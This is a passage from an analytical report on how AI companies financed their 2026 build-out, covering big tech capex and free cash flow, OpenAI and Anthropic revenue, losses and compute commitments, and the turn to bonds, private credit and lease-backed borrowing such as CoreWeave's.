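Over twelve months, the picture is milder for Alphabet and for the group. Alphabet's free cash flow for the year to September was still positive, at $19.7 billion, though it had fallen by 73 percent. For the four companies together, Fitzgerald counts $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon is the exception. Amazon (2026) reported a twelve-month outflow of $42.4 billion, compared with an inflow of $14.8 billion the year before. (By coincidence, $42.4 billion is also roughly what its operations brought in during the third quarter.)

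Microsoft's surplus is partly due to chance, because some outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late and the company spent less than planned. It expects capital expenditure, including leases, to rise from $45.2 billion to more than $50 billion in the following quarter.

### Alphabet's third quarter, step by step

Alphabet's accounts show how a company can earn a large profit and still run short of cash. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, gives the main items, from which the rest follows:

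| Alphabet, July to September 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Net income | 26.5 |
| Depreciation, employees' stock pay, investment losses and other non-cash items | +33.2 |
| Cash tied up in inventory, unpaid bills, taxes and similar items | −17.4 |
| **Cash from operations** | **42.3** |
| Capex | −51.4 |
| **Free cash flow** | **−9.1** |
| New borrowing | +28.7 |
| New shares sold | +12.4 |

Items such as depreciation reduce profit but use no cash that quarter, so the cash calculation adds them back. Alphabet used cash to pay taxes and build up inventory, and customers owed it more money that it had not yet collected. That left $42.3 billion to cover capex of $51.4 billion.

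Most of the $9.1 billion gap came from outside the data center program. Alphabet paid a European Union fine of $5.2 billion during the quarter and put another $3.2 billion into inventory, largely to support sales of TPU systems. Without those two items, the gap would have been about $0.7 billion.

The next quarter looks harder, because Alphabet has to spend another $63–73 billion between October and December to meet its guidance for 2026. If operations bring in $42 billion again, spending will exceed that cash by $21–31 billion. Alphabet seems to have prepared for this, because its borrowing and share sales in the third quarter raised $32 billion more than it needed to cover that quarter's gap. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company had already announced an $84.8 billion share sale in June.

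Amazon's gap was much wider. It invested $75.9 billion in the third quarter, and cash from its operations covered 56 percent of that. 董 reports in *-335亿美元！亚马逊的这个数字，“吓蒙”了市场* that Amazon took on $48.1 billion of new long-term debt in the same three months.

### How much do AI and cloud customers pay for?

Cash from operations mixes revenue from AI and cloud services with profits from older businesses such as search advertising, retail and office software. Only the AI and cloud revenue counts as self-financing. No company publishes the split, but segment accounts allow rough upper estimates.

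Google Cloud's operating income was $11.1 billion in the third quarter, up from $3.6 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That figure is after depreciation, so the cloud business brought in more cash. But even if all $8.4 billion of Alphabet's depreciation belonged to Google Cloud, the total would be $19.5 billion before tax, or 38 percent of Alphabet's capex. Search, YouTube and Google's other consumer services earned $39.2 billion in operating income. Older businesses and investors are therefore probably paying for most of what Alphabet builds.

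Amazon Web Services (AWS) earned $17.8 billion of Amazon's $28.1 billion in operating income, and the retail side, which includes advertising, earned the rest. All of Amazon's operations together covered 56 percent of its capex, so AWS alone must have covered less than that, because retail contributed too.

Microsoft is harder to judge because, although it now publishes Azure's revenue, it does not publish Azure's profit. Microsoft Cloud, with $63.9 billion of revenue, combines Azure with subscriptions to software such as Word and Excel. Microsoft's operations pay for all of its building, but an unknown part of the money comes from people who would have bought the software anyway.

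Profit can also come in a form that a company cannot spend on chips. Amazon (2026) reported net income of $62.6 billion for the second quarter, but this included $53.4 billion of pre-tax income, mainly from its stake in Anthropic. A rise in the value of shares brings in no cash until the owner sells them.

At Alphabet, self-financing (r in the extended version of Richardson's equations) seems to be catching up with the money from older businesses (part of g). Google Cloud's operating income tripled in a year, while revenue from Google's consumer services grew by 11 percent. Some of the cloud revenue comes from AI developers such as OpenAI that spend investors' money, so that revenue is less secure than it looks from the growth rates.

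### Meta's return comes through advertising

Meta has no significant cloud business. Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion in revenue in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Its AI systems choose which content and ads people see on Facebook and Instagram. Better choices keep people on the apps longer and make them more likely to buy advertised products, so Meta can show more ads and charge more for each. The number of ads it showed rose by 10 percent in a year, and the average price per ad rose by 14 percent.

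This makes the definition of self-financing hard to apply to Meta. Advertising is its older business, but part of the advertising revenue is a return on AI, and Meta didn't disclose how much. It reported that advertisers who followed its AI assistant's recommendations increased their ad spending by 9 percent compared with similar businesses that didn't, but companies that try a new tool may already have been about to grow.

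Meta's quarterly revenue rose by $13.4 billion in a year. If AI had caused the entire increase, and serving the extra ads had cost nothing, the increase would have paid for 38 percent of the quarter's $34.9 billion of capex. This estimate is generous, since Meta's advertising would surely have grown somewhat without new data centers, but it leaves out AI's contribution to the revenue Meta was already earning.

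Meta is also building for products that do not yet pay for themselves. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up its personal agent, Muse, within six weeks of its launch, but Meta gave no revenue figure for it. Meta describes Muse as very compute-intensive and is funding it with advertising revenue until it becomes more cost-efficient. The company expects a more than tenfold improvement within a year.

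### A profitable build-out can burn cash for years

A company pays most of the cost of a data center before the center opens and earns the money back over several years. If the company keeps expanding, it can keep spending more on new centers than it earns from existing ones, so its free cash flow can stay negative even if every center is a good investment.

Suppose a company builds one data center in the first year and doubles the number it builds every year after that. Each center costs $100 million, brings in a fixed amount of cash in each of the next five years, and is then worthless. In one case, each center brings in $30 million a year, or $150 million in total. In the other, it brings in $15 million a year, or $75 million in total, so the company loses a quarter of its investment.

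| Year | Centers built | Free cash flow at $30 million a year each | Free cash flow at $15 million a year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −$100 million | −$100 million |
| 2 | 2 | −$170 million | −$185 million |
| 3 | 4 | −$310 million | −$355 million |
| 4 | 8 | −$590 million | −$695 million |

For the first few years, an outsider could hardly tell the good investment from the bad one. Positive cash flow doesn't prove that an investment is good either. If the company stops building after the fourth year, its 15 centers bring in $450 million in the fifth year if the investment is good and $225 million if it is bad. Cash flow is positive in both cases, even though the company will never recover what it spent on the bad investment.

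The same caution applies to 董's complaint that each extra dollar AWS earns comes with almost four dollars of new spending. The ratio is about right. AWS's annualized revenue rose by about $52 billion in a year, to $184 billion, while Amazon's capex over the same twelve months was $211 billion. But the ratio compares one year of extra revenue with the price of assets that should last several years. If the extra revenue continued for six years, it would total more than $310 billion. Amazon would have to pay for electricity and staff out of that, but some of the $211 billion went into warehouses and some into equipment that wasn't yet producing revenue, so these figures don't settle whether the spending will pay for itself.

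王 cites a forecast by S&P Global Ratings for these four companies plus Oracle and SpaceX. S&P expects negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and a recovery only by about 2029. If the forecast is right, lenders and shareholders will not know for years what their money has bought.

### How long does a chip last?

Free cash flow falls by the full price of a chip in the quarter when the company pays for it. To calculate reported profit, the company spreads that price over the chip's expected life, which it has to estimate. Alphabet generally assumes six years for servers and networking equipment, which made up about 65 percent of its investment in computing infrastructure in the third quarter. It assumes seven to 40 years for data centers.

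The depreciation period makes a large difference to Alphabet's reported profit but doesn't change the cash it pays for equipment. If Alphabet spends $200 billion in 2026, the middle of its guidance, about $130 billion of that will go on servers and networking equipment. Depreciation on this equipment is about $22 billion a year over six years. If the equipment lasted only three years, depreciation would be about $43 billion a year, which would lower profit by almost $22 billion in each of the first three years and raise it by the same amount in each of the next three. Alphabet's operating income is running at about $160 billion a year.

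If Alphabet assumed a six-year life for its chips, half their price, or $65 billion, would still be on the books as an asset after three years. If newer chips had made them worthless by then, Alphabet would have to write off that $65 billion at once, and its reported profits for those three years would have been too high.

Nobody yet knows whether six years is too long. New chips do more work for the same electricity, which lowers what customers will pay to use old ones. Customers still use old chips for now because demand is so strong. D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that customers were taking new capacity almost as fast as the company could install it. Current demand is weak evidence of how long chips stay useful, because almost any working chip is worth something during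 a shortage.

Depreciation is also the part of these accounts that most resembles Richardson's fatigue, because it grows with what a company has already built and lags behind spending. Alphabet's capex rose by 114 percent in a year, but its depreciation rose by only 49 percent, to $8.4 billion a quarter. If Alphabet held capex at $51.4 billion a quarter, depreciation on servers and networking equipment alone would reach about $33 billion a quarter within six years. Revenue would have to grow a great deal just to keep profit where it is. Meta already expected infrastructure costs, including higher depreciation and rented cloud capacity, to account for most of its expense growth in 2026.

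### What shareholders did in October 2026

Shareholders had been bearing part of the cost for some time. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the four companies and Oracle spent $13.6 billion buying back their own shares in the first nine months of 2026, 83 percent less than a year earlier. Dividends and buybacks together took 9.3 percent of the cash from their operations, down from 27.4 percent. For a company, the choice between guns and butter is partly a choice between data centers and payments to shareholders, and these companies were shifting toward data centers.

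Meta reported its third-quarter results on October 21. Its shares rose at first but ended the next day down 7 percent. In *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, Phillips (2026) interprets the fall as a sign of growing concern about the spending. Alphabet reported a week later, and its shares fell 12.6 percent the following day, their largest one-day fall since the company went public. Amazon's shares dropped about 7 percent in after-hours trading on October 29. Shares in Microsoft, the only one of the four with cash left over, rose 2.9 percent after its results, as 陆 (2026) reports in *微软最新财报出炉*.

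Each company had other bad news besides negative cash flow, so the market may not have been punishing cash flow itself. On the day Meta reported, a judge in New Mexico ordered it to pay $25 billion in penalties over an old privacy scandal. Google's search revenue grew by 12 percent when analysts had expected 15. Amazon gave a cautious forecast for the holiday season. Analysts disagreed about Alphabet. Some blamed the slowdown in search, while Luke Lango, an independent analyst, thought investors were punishing the company for paying for AI with shareholders' money instead of its own cash. Mark Schilsky of JPMorgan believes investors care "so much more about EPS than FCF", meaning earnings per share rather than free cash flow. If he is right, the assumed life of a chip may matter more to share prices than the cash a company burns.

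### Did anyone cut their plans?

None of the four companies cut its plans because shareholders objected. This is how their guidance for 2026 changed over the year, in billions of dollars:

| | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | at least 140 (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 175 | 170 |

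Microsoft's reduction reflects the late deliveries, not a decision to build less.

Amazon kept its spending guidance for the year at $220 billion, though it had already spent about $172 billion by the end of September. Keeping to that total would mean spending only about $48 billion in the last quarter, 37 percent less than in the third. This suggests that either the company is about to slow its spending sharply or the guidance is out of date. The second seems more likely, since Amazon also expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027.

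None of the four gave a figure for 2027. Alphabet expects a significant increase, and Gerut reports an expectation of about $300 billion. Meta said that it would keep investing heavily. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' combined spending is likely to reach a trillion dollars, more than the United States spent on its military in 2025. For the wider industry, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) cites an S&P Global forecast of $1.2 trillion, up from $790 billion in 2026.

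October was a weak test of whether shareholders can restrain AI investment, because companies publish their guidance with their results, before the market has reacted. Amazon is a partial exception. It confirmed its plans on the evening of the day Alphabet's shares fell by 12.6 percent, so its managers knew how investors might respond. The companies' next guidance, due with their results in early 2027, will be the first they write knowing all of October's share-price losses.

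Shareholders also have limited power to enforce their demands. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, and the company is creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening his control. It also has more than $82 billion in cash and securities, so it could run a deficit like the third quarter's for years without outside funding. A lower share price does make it more expensive to raise money by issuing shares, which matters most to Alphabet because it has relied on new shares the most.

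A company that wanted to slow down would find it hard to do so quickly. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of future commitments, some of which run past 2031. They consist of $924 billion of purchases and $152 billion of leases and other obligations, and cover energy and inventory as well as data centers. The total is more than five times Alphabet's planned capex for 2026. Even if shareholders forced Alphabet to slow down, it would still owe its suppliers for much of what it had agreed to buy.

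## OpenAI and Anthropic: revenue, losses and outside capital

The cloud companies' accounts mix AI revenue with profits from search, shopping and office software. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, sell little besides AI, so it should be easier to see whether their customers pay for their growth. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue covered a little under half of OpenAI's costs and almost all of Anthropic's.

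### Revenue since 2023

Anthropic had revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* from the prospectus it filed before its stock market listing. OpenAI's revenue was much higher at the start of this period. Press reports at the time put it at an annual rate of more than $1 billion during 2023 and at about $3.7 billion for 2024. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which leaked to the journalist Ed Zitron, show $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

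Anthropic overtook it in the second quarter of 2026:

| Revenue, $ billion | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13.1 | 4.6 |
| January–March 2026 | about 5.7 | 4.7 |
| April–June 2026 | 6.7 | 11.6 |
| July–September 2026 | 10.0 | 17.0 |

The OpenAI figures for 2026 come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The first-quarter figure is calculated from the second quarter's growth rate. Anthropic's figures come from *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Auditors have checked Anthropic's yearly figures but not its quarterly ones for 2026.

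Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, while OpenAI's rose from 18 percent to almost 50 percent, helped by new models and aggressive price cuts. OpenAI's sales to businesses doubled during the quarter and now make up more than half of its revenue, 金融界 reports in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Advertising in ChatGPT, which began in February, still brings in only about $1 billion a year, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*.

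Both companies grew by about half in the same three months, so neither can have grown mainly by taking the other's customers. But they do compete on price. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second quarter and the third. Such price cuts lower r, the reinvestment rate.

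### Annualized revenue, and who counts the cloud provider's share

Both companies often describe their size by annualized revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. A company that sells $4 billion of services in September has annualized revenue of $48 billion, even if it sold far less over the previous twelve months. OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of September, but its revenue for the whole quarter, multiplied by four, is $40 billion, because revenue grew during the quarter. Investors follow annualized revenue closely and treat it as the clearest sign of demand, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*.

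In September 2026, several outlets put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) attributes the difference to accounting methods. Anthropic uses gross accounting, so if a customer buys $100 of its AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI uses net accounting for certain partner sales, recording only its own share. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method.

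The choice between gross and net accounting doesn't change how much money is available for building. Suppose the provider keeps $20 of the $100 and the AI company has other costs of $60. Profit is $20 under both methods, but that is 20 percent of gross revenue and 25 percent of net revenue. Gross accounting therefore makes a company look bigger and less profitable for its size.

It also explains much of Anthropic's apparent lead. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $80 billion by the end of October. That is $30 billion more than OpenAI's reported figure for September, but only about $10 billion more than OpenAI's restated figure.

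OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, Fortune reported in December, citing The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI says its revenue is growing rapidly, and its quarterly revenue could still rise despite two flat months. If annualized revenue stayed at $50 billion through December, fourth-quarter revenue would be $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter, because annualized revenue had already risen to nearly $50 billion by the end of September.

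### What customers cover and what investors must add

To find out how much an AI company needs from investors, start with its revenue and subtract the cost of serving customers, then the cost of training and research, then everything else. If the result is negative, someone other than the customers has to pay. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives the two main costs for Anthropic in the first half of 2026:

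| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 |
| Cost of serving customers | −2.4 |
| Research and development, including training | −9.7 |
| Everything else | −4.9 |
| **Operating loss** | **−0.7** |

Kahn describes the $9.7 billion as computing and infrastructure, but Anthropic's total computing bill for those six months was about $8.9 billion, so the figure probably includes researchers' pay and other costs. "Everything else" is the remainder, which should include sales, administration and probably the cloud providers' share of partner sales.

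Anthropic generated cash over the half-year despite its operating loss. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that operations brought in $3.93 billion and capex was only $482 million, leaving free cash flow of about $3.45 billion. Anthropic could have covered its spending in those six months without any new investors, but it still raised $110.8 billion from financing.

In the third quarter, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. According to the prospectus, as quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the main causes were $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. The donation charges used no cash, and operations still generated roughly $2.7 billion in cash.

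Anthropic's net loss is far larger, at $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but it is a poor guide to how much money the company needs. About $94 billion of it came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Holders of such notes can exchange them for shares, so the notes become worth more when Anthropic's valuation rises. Anthropic has to record that increase as a loss, even though no money leaves the company.

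OpenAI is losing far more money on its operations. Its third-quarter revenue was $10.0 billion and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, so its adjusted costs were $20.9 billion. The adjusted figures exclude $2.6 billion of stock pay. From the second quarter to the third, OpenAI's revenue rose by $3.3 billion and its adjusted costs by $4.1 billion. On the same adjusted basis, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its costs by about $5.0 billion.

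Here too, the loss overstates the cash that investors had to supply, at least in 2025. OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion that year, on costs of $34 billion, but used only $8.5 billion of cash, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026). OpenAI projects a total outflow of about $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to the same report. That averages $56 billion a year, more than six times the 2025 outflow.

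OpenAI's growth depends mainly on investors, while Anthropic's operations were paying for themselves in 2026. But Anthropic's low capital spending understates how much its growth relies on outside capital. The company rents most of its computing from suppliers that paid for the buildings and chips, partly with borrowed money, so much of the outside capital funding its growth appears in other companies' accounts.

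### Can each model repay its own training?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended AI companies' losses in interviews by arguing that each model may earn back more than its training cost, while the company loses money because it is already paying for a more expensive successor.

An invented example shows how this works. A company trains one model a year and sells it the following year. After the cost of serving customers, every model earns twice what it cost to train. Training costs grow fivefold a year until the fourth year, when they stop growing:

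| Year | Earnings from the last model, $ billion | Training the next model, $ billion | Company's result, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| 3 | 10 | −25 | −15 |
| 4 | 50 | −25 | +25 |

Each model earns back more than it cost to train, but the company loses more each year until it stops raising its training budget. If each model earns back twice its training cost, the company loses money in any year when it spends more than twice as much on training as the year before.

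Neither company publishes earnings or training costs for individual models, so only a rough test of the argument is possible. For Anthropic, the test compares computing costs in 2025 with earnings in early 2026. Its computing bill for 2025 was about $7.3 billion, if Tully's ratio of revenue to computing costs for the last quarter is right. In the first half of 2026, its revenue minus all costs except research was about $9.0 billion. That is more than the entire 2025 computing bill, which includes the computing used to serve customers. In other respects the test favors the argument, because it leaves out what Anthropic paid its researchers in 2025, and some of the revenue must have come from models whose training ran into 2026. Even so, the argument seems to hold for Anthropic.

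For OpenAI, the available figures allow only a weaker test, which is whether the company would make money if it did no research. Its adjusted loss in the third quarter was 52 percent of its adjusted costs, so it would have broken even without research only if research made up at least 52 percent of those costs. That is quite possible, as research was about 57 percent of Anthropic's costs in the first half of the year. But breaking even without research would not show that revenue from OpenAI's earlier models had covered the cost of training them.

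A more basic weakness of the argument is that it treats the next model as an optional expansion, when a company that skipped it would soon lose customers. Sacra notes that many businesses use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which is better for a task. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links Anthropic's slower third quarter to a period when its models compared less well with its rivals'. Part of a company's training spending only maintains its existing revenue, much like a cloud company's spending on replacing worn-out chips.

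If half of Anthropic's research spending in the first half of 2026 was upkeep of this kind, the company still had more than $4 billion left to pay for expansion. If all of it was upkeep, Anthropic was slightly unprofitable in the ordinary sense, and a calmer year later on would not fix that. Rivalry raises the share of research spending that goes to upkeep, because the faster competitors release models, the sooner an existing one stops selling.

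### Computing for customers or for the next model

The same chips can usually serve customers or train models, so an AI company with limited computing has to divide it between earning revenue now and developing a better model. Anthropic seems to put most of its computing into research. Serving customers cost the company $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, and the computing portion of that was at most 27 percent of its total computing bill. Some of the rest may have gone to free users and internal work.

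Suppose two companies each have 100 units of computing. Each unit serving customers earns $3 million a quarter, and training the next model takes 280 units for one quarter, or fewer units for proportionally longer. A company that puts 70 units on training has the model ready in four quarters, while one that puts 50 on training needs 5.6. If the new model doubles what each serving unit earns and the faster company keeps 70 units on training, it takes in $648 million over those 5.6 quarters, compared with $840 million for the slower one. The faster company earns more revenue over that period only if the new model more than triples earnings per unit, but it also has a head start on the model after that.

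In this example, a company with no competitors that was focused on the next year or two would use more of its chips to serve customers. It would use fewer if it feared losing those customers to a better model or hoped for a much larger market later. Rivalry therefore makes an AI company less self-financing in the short run, because it diverts computing power from paying customers.

Outside capital makes the choice easier, because the company can rent more computing for both purposes. Anthropic did this in the third quarter of 2026. Short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones, accounted for about half of its $9.9 billion computing bill that quarter. Its spending on computing per dollar of revenue fell from $2.51 at the start of 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, then rose to 58 cents in the third.

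Computing costs began to put pressure on Anthropic in the third quarter. The company spent four-fifths of its extra revenue on extra computing, and its adjusted operating margin fell from 19 to 15 percent. In the extended equations, r falls when the price of capability rises. Anthropic nevertheless signed contracts for much more computing.

### Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments

By early November 2026, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Sacra reports that about $69.8 billion falls due within a year of September 30 and $447.5 billion before 2031. The long contracts should be cheaper than the short-term computing they replace. Nolan connects them to Anthropic Direct, the company's plan for its own dedicated infrastructure.

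The payments before 2031 average about $105 billion a year. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent on computing at a rate of about $39 billion a year. If computing continued to take 58% of revenue, the company would need average revenue of about $180 billion a year to support those payments. Its annualized third-quarter revenue was $68 billion.

Anthropic has committed to spend much more than its customers have committed to pay it. Kahn points out that many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic must pay much of what it has committed even if they do. Tully counted $630 billion of contracts in the first version of the prospectus and found that Anthropic could not cancel about 70 percent of that amount, or $441 billion. At the end of September, customers had contracted for $13.8 billion of services that Anthropic had not yet delivered.

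Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900 percent, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. But the five largest customers brought in about a quarter of revenue, so a few of them leaving or cutting back could noticeably reduce it.

These contracts change when cost would restrain the company. A firm that rents capacity by the month can cut spending as soon as revenue disappoints, but one with fixed payments must keep paying for capacity it ordered years earlier, which leaves less money for anything new. In Richardson's model, fatigue restrains a country as it arms, whereas Anthropic may build freely for several years and then feel the cost of its 2026 decisions around 2030.

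### What investors are paying for

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. The Associated Press reported a base offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion, the largest on record. Anthropic may not have received all of that money, because its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) described a plan for existing shareholders to sell some of the shares and keep the proceeds.

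At the end of June, Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had raised $141.1 billion since its founding, so its growth up to then had used a net total of less than $10 billion of investors' money. The money from the new shares will therefore pay for future commitments more than for past losses.

At the offering price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Buyers at that price are paying for future revenue. If growth has slowed in four years and investors value the company at only five times its revenue, it would need revenue of $300 billion a year for those buyers just to break even. That is more than four times the third-quarter rate and would require growth of about 45 percent a year.

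Some of the expected growth depends on AI that speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that this is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company would lose to its rivals without it. The amended version adds that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. In Sytsma's simulations, leads based on self-improvement became extreme much more often than leads based on reinvested income. An investor who believes this has reason to accept years of losses, but also to fear backing the company that comes second.

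Public shareholders have little control over Anthropic. A company organized by its seven co-founders holds a class of shares that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, and a separate trust can choose most of the directors. Public shareholders who think Anthropic is spending too much can't outvote the founders, but they can sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones.

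### When expectations change

AI shares fell on October 8, 2026, on news that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion instead of $70 billion, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*. The difference was due to accounting, and OpenAI's customers were paying as much as before. The news still made capital more expensive for the whole industry for a time, although it didn't reduce any company's revenue.

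Such a change affects a company only when it needs new money. At the end of September, before its offering, Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, almost twice the payments due in the following year. Its share price fell below the offering price within a week of the listing and was about 45 percent above it on December 4, according to Fortune, but these moves did not change how much cash the company had.

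OpenAI is more exposed. It has delayed its own listing until 2027 and is raising money privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). The first part of that round raised $11 billion, roughly equal to its adjusted operating loss for one quarter. To raise $56 billion, the yearly average of its projected outflow, OpenAI would have to sell about 4.5 percent of itself at the current valuation. If the valuation halved, it would have to sell about 9 percent, assuming it could still find buyers.

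Revenue is steadier than outside capital as long as customers find the product useful, though perhaps not as steady as one would like. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage that customers can reduce at any time. If some of those customers are start-ups funded by investors, a loss of investor confidence would lower Anthropic's sales as well as its share price. Even the years in which its accounts show it financing itself would have depended partly on those investors.

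## Debt and circular deals: can lenders and investors stop the build-up?

Lenders have more power over an AI company than shareholders do. A shareholder who loses faith in the company can sell the shares to someone else, but the company keeps the money it raised. A company that relies on debt must pay interest on fixed dates and repay or refinance each loan when it falls due, so it needs its lenders' continued confidence. This mattered little while the big AI companies used mainly their own cash, but by 2025 they were borrowing heavily.

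### From cash to debt

*Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) was an early description of the shift to debt, by economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had long carried less debt for their size than other American companies because their profits paid for their investment. The economists expected spending on data centers to outgrow those profits and the companies to borrow the difference, since selling new shares dilutes existing owners and works only when markets are receptive. Markets were quite receptive to new shares from Alphabet and Anthropic later in 2026, but borrowing also grew.

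Some of the debt is private credit, meaning loans that investment funds negotiate directly with a borrower and hold until the borrower repays them. Outstanding private credit to AI-related companies grew from almost nothing to more than $200 billion in about a decade, and from less than 1 percent to almost 8 percent of all private credit. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that it could reach $300–600 billion by 2030. The funds lent on much the same terms as they gave other borrowers:

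| Private credit loans | AI-related companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Average size | $169 million | $90 million |
| Interest above the benchmark rate | 6.2 points | 6.1 points |
| Length | 4.7 years | 4.8 years |
| Share with collateral | 46% | 48% |

These terms suggest that lenders see AI companies as about as risky as their other borrowers, while shareholders have priced in extraordinary profits. Aldasoro and colleagues infer that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating the profits.

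It is also possible that both are right. Suppose a company owes $3 billion and has an even chance of being worth $2 billion or $40 billion. Its shares are valuable because it might be worth $40 billion, but in that case the lender still gets only $3 billion plus interest, and it loses a third of its money if the company is worth $2 billion. The comparison also mixes different companies. The loans went to firms that the data provider PitchBook classifies under AI, big data or cloud technology, many of them presumably much smaller than the companies behind the rise in share prices.

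The bond market is now a bigger source of money than private credit. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the global economy*, report that AI firms sold $79 billion of bonds in 2023 and $243 billion in 2025, raising their share of all bonds issued by nonfinancial companies from about 4 to 8 percent. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies alone to issue more than $305 billion in 2026, over twice their 2025 total. That would be about 8 percent of investment-grade corporate bonds, which rating agencies consider fairly safe. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*, puts AI's share of investment-grade issuance much higher, at nearly half, probably because that figure defines AI companies more broadly.

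Bonds are only part of what these companies owe. The Bank of England puts their total exposure at just over $4 trillion, including debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026). The estimate covers Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX (Faisal, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, 2026). It measures what the six might have to pay, not expected losses, and much of it will come due only over many years.

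Separate legal entities do some of the borrowing. Meta is building its Hyperion campus in Louisiana through a $27 billion joint venture, and R&D World reports that the debt belongs to Beignet Investor LLC. In such arrangements, the entity borrows and builds, and the technology company pays to use the result. The debt stays off the technology company's balance sheet even though the lenders are relying on its payments. BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026) points out that many such leases contain exit clauses and that the parties disclose little about the terms, so the same asset might serve as collateral for more than one loan. If a cloud company uses an exit clause, it can cut its spending quickly, and the entity's lenders have to find another tenant.

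Rising interest rates are the closest parallel here to Richardson's fatigue, since they could increase gradually with the amount borrowed. The Bank of England suspects that AI investment is already helping to push up real interest rates around the world. But the direct effect on the builders is small. An extra percentage point on $305 billion of bonds costs about $3 billion a year, while the four biggest cloud companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on capex in 2026. Other borrowers also pay the higher rates, including governments that are rearming on credit. For the largest builders, then, lenders' willingness to lend matters much more than the interest rate.

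### CoreWeave: borrowing against a customer's promise

CoreWeave rents out Nvidia's AI chips, which it buys largely with debt. It has no search engine or software business to provide other income. The company began as a cryptocurrency miner and went public in March 2025. Its prospectus reported 2024 revenue of $1.9 billion, 62 percent of it from Microsoft, and debt of about $8 billion.

For its main loans, CoreWeave signs a customer to a multi-year contract, and a subsidiary takes over the contract along with the chips needed to fulfill it. Lenders advance money as the chips arrive. The customer's payments go toward the subsidiary's running costs and the loan before CoreWeave can use what is left. Used chips lose value quickly, so the lenders rely mostly on the customer to pay.

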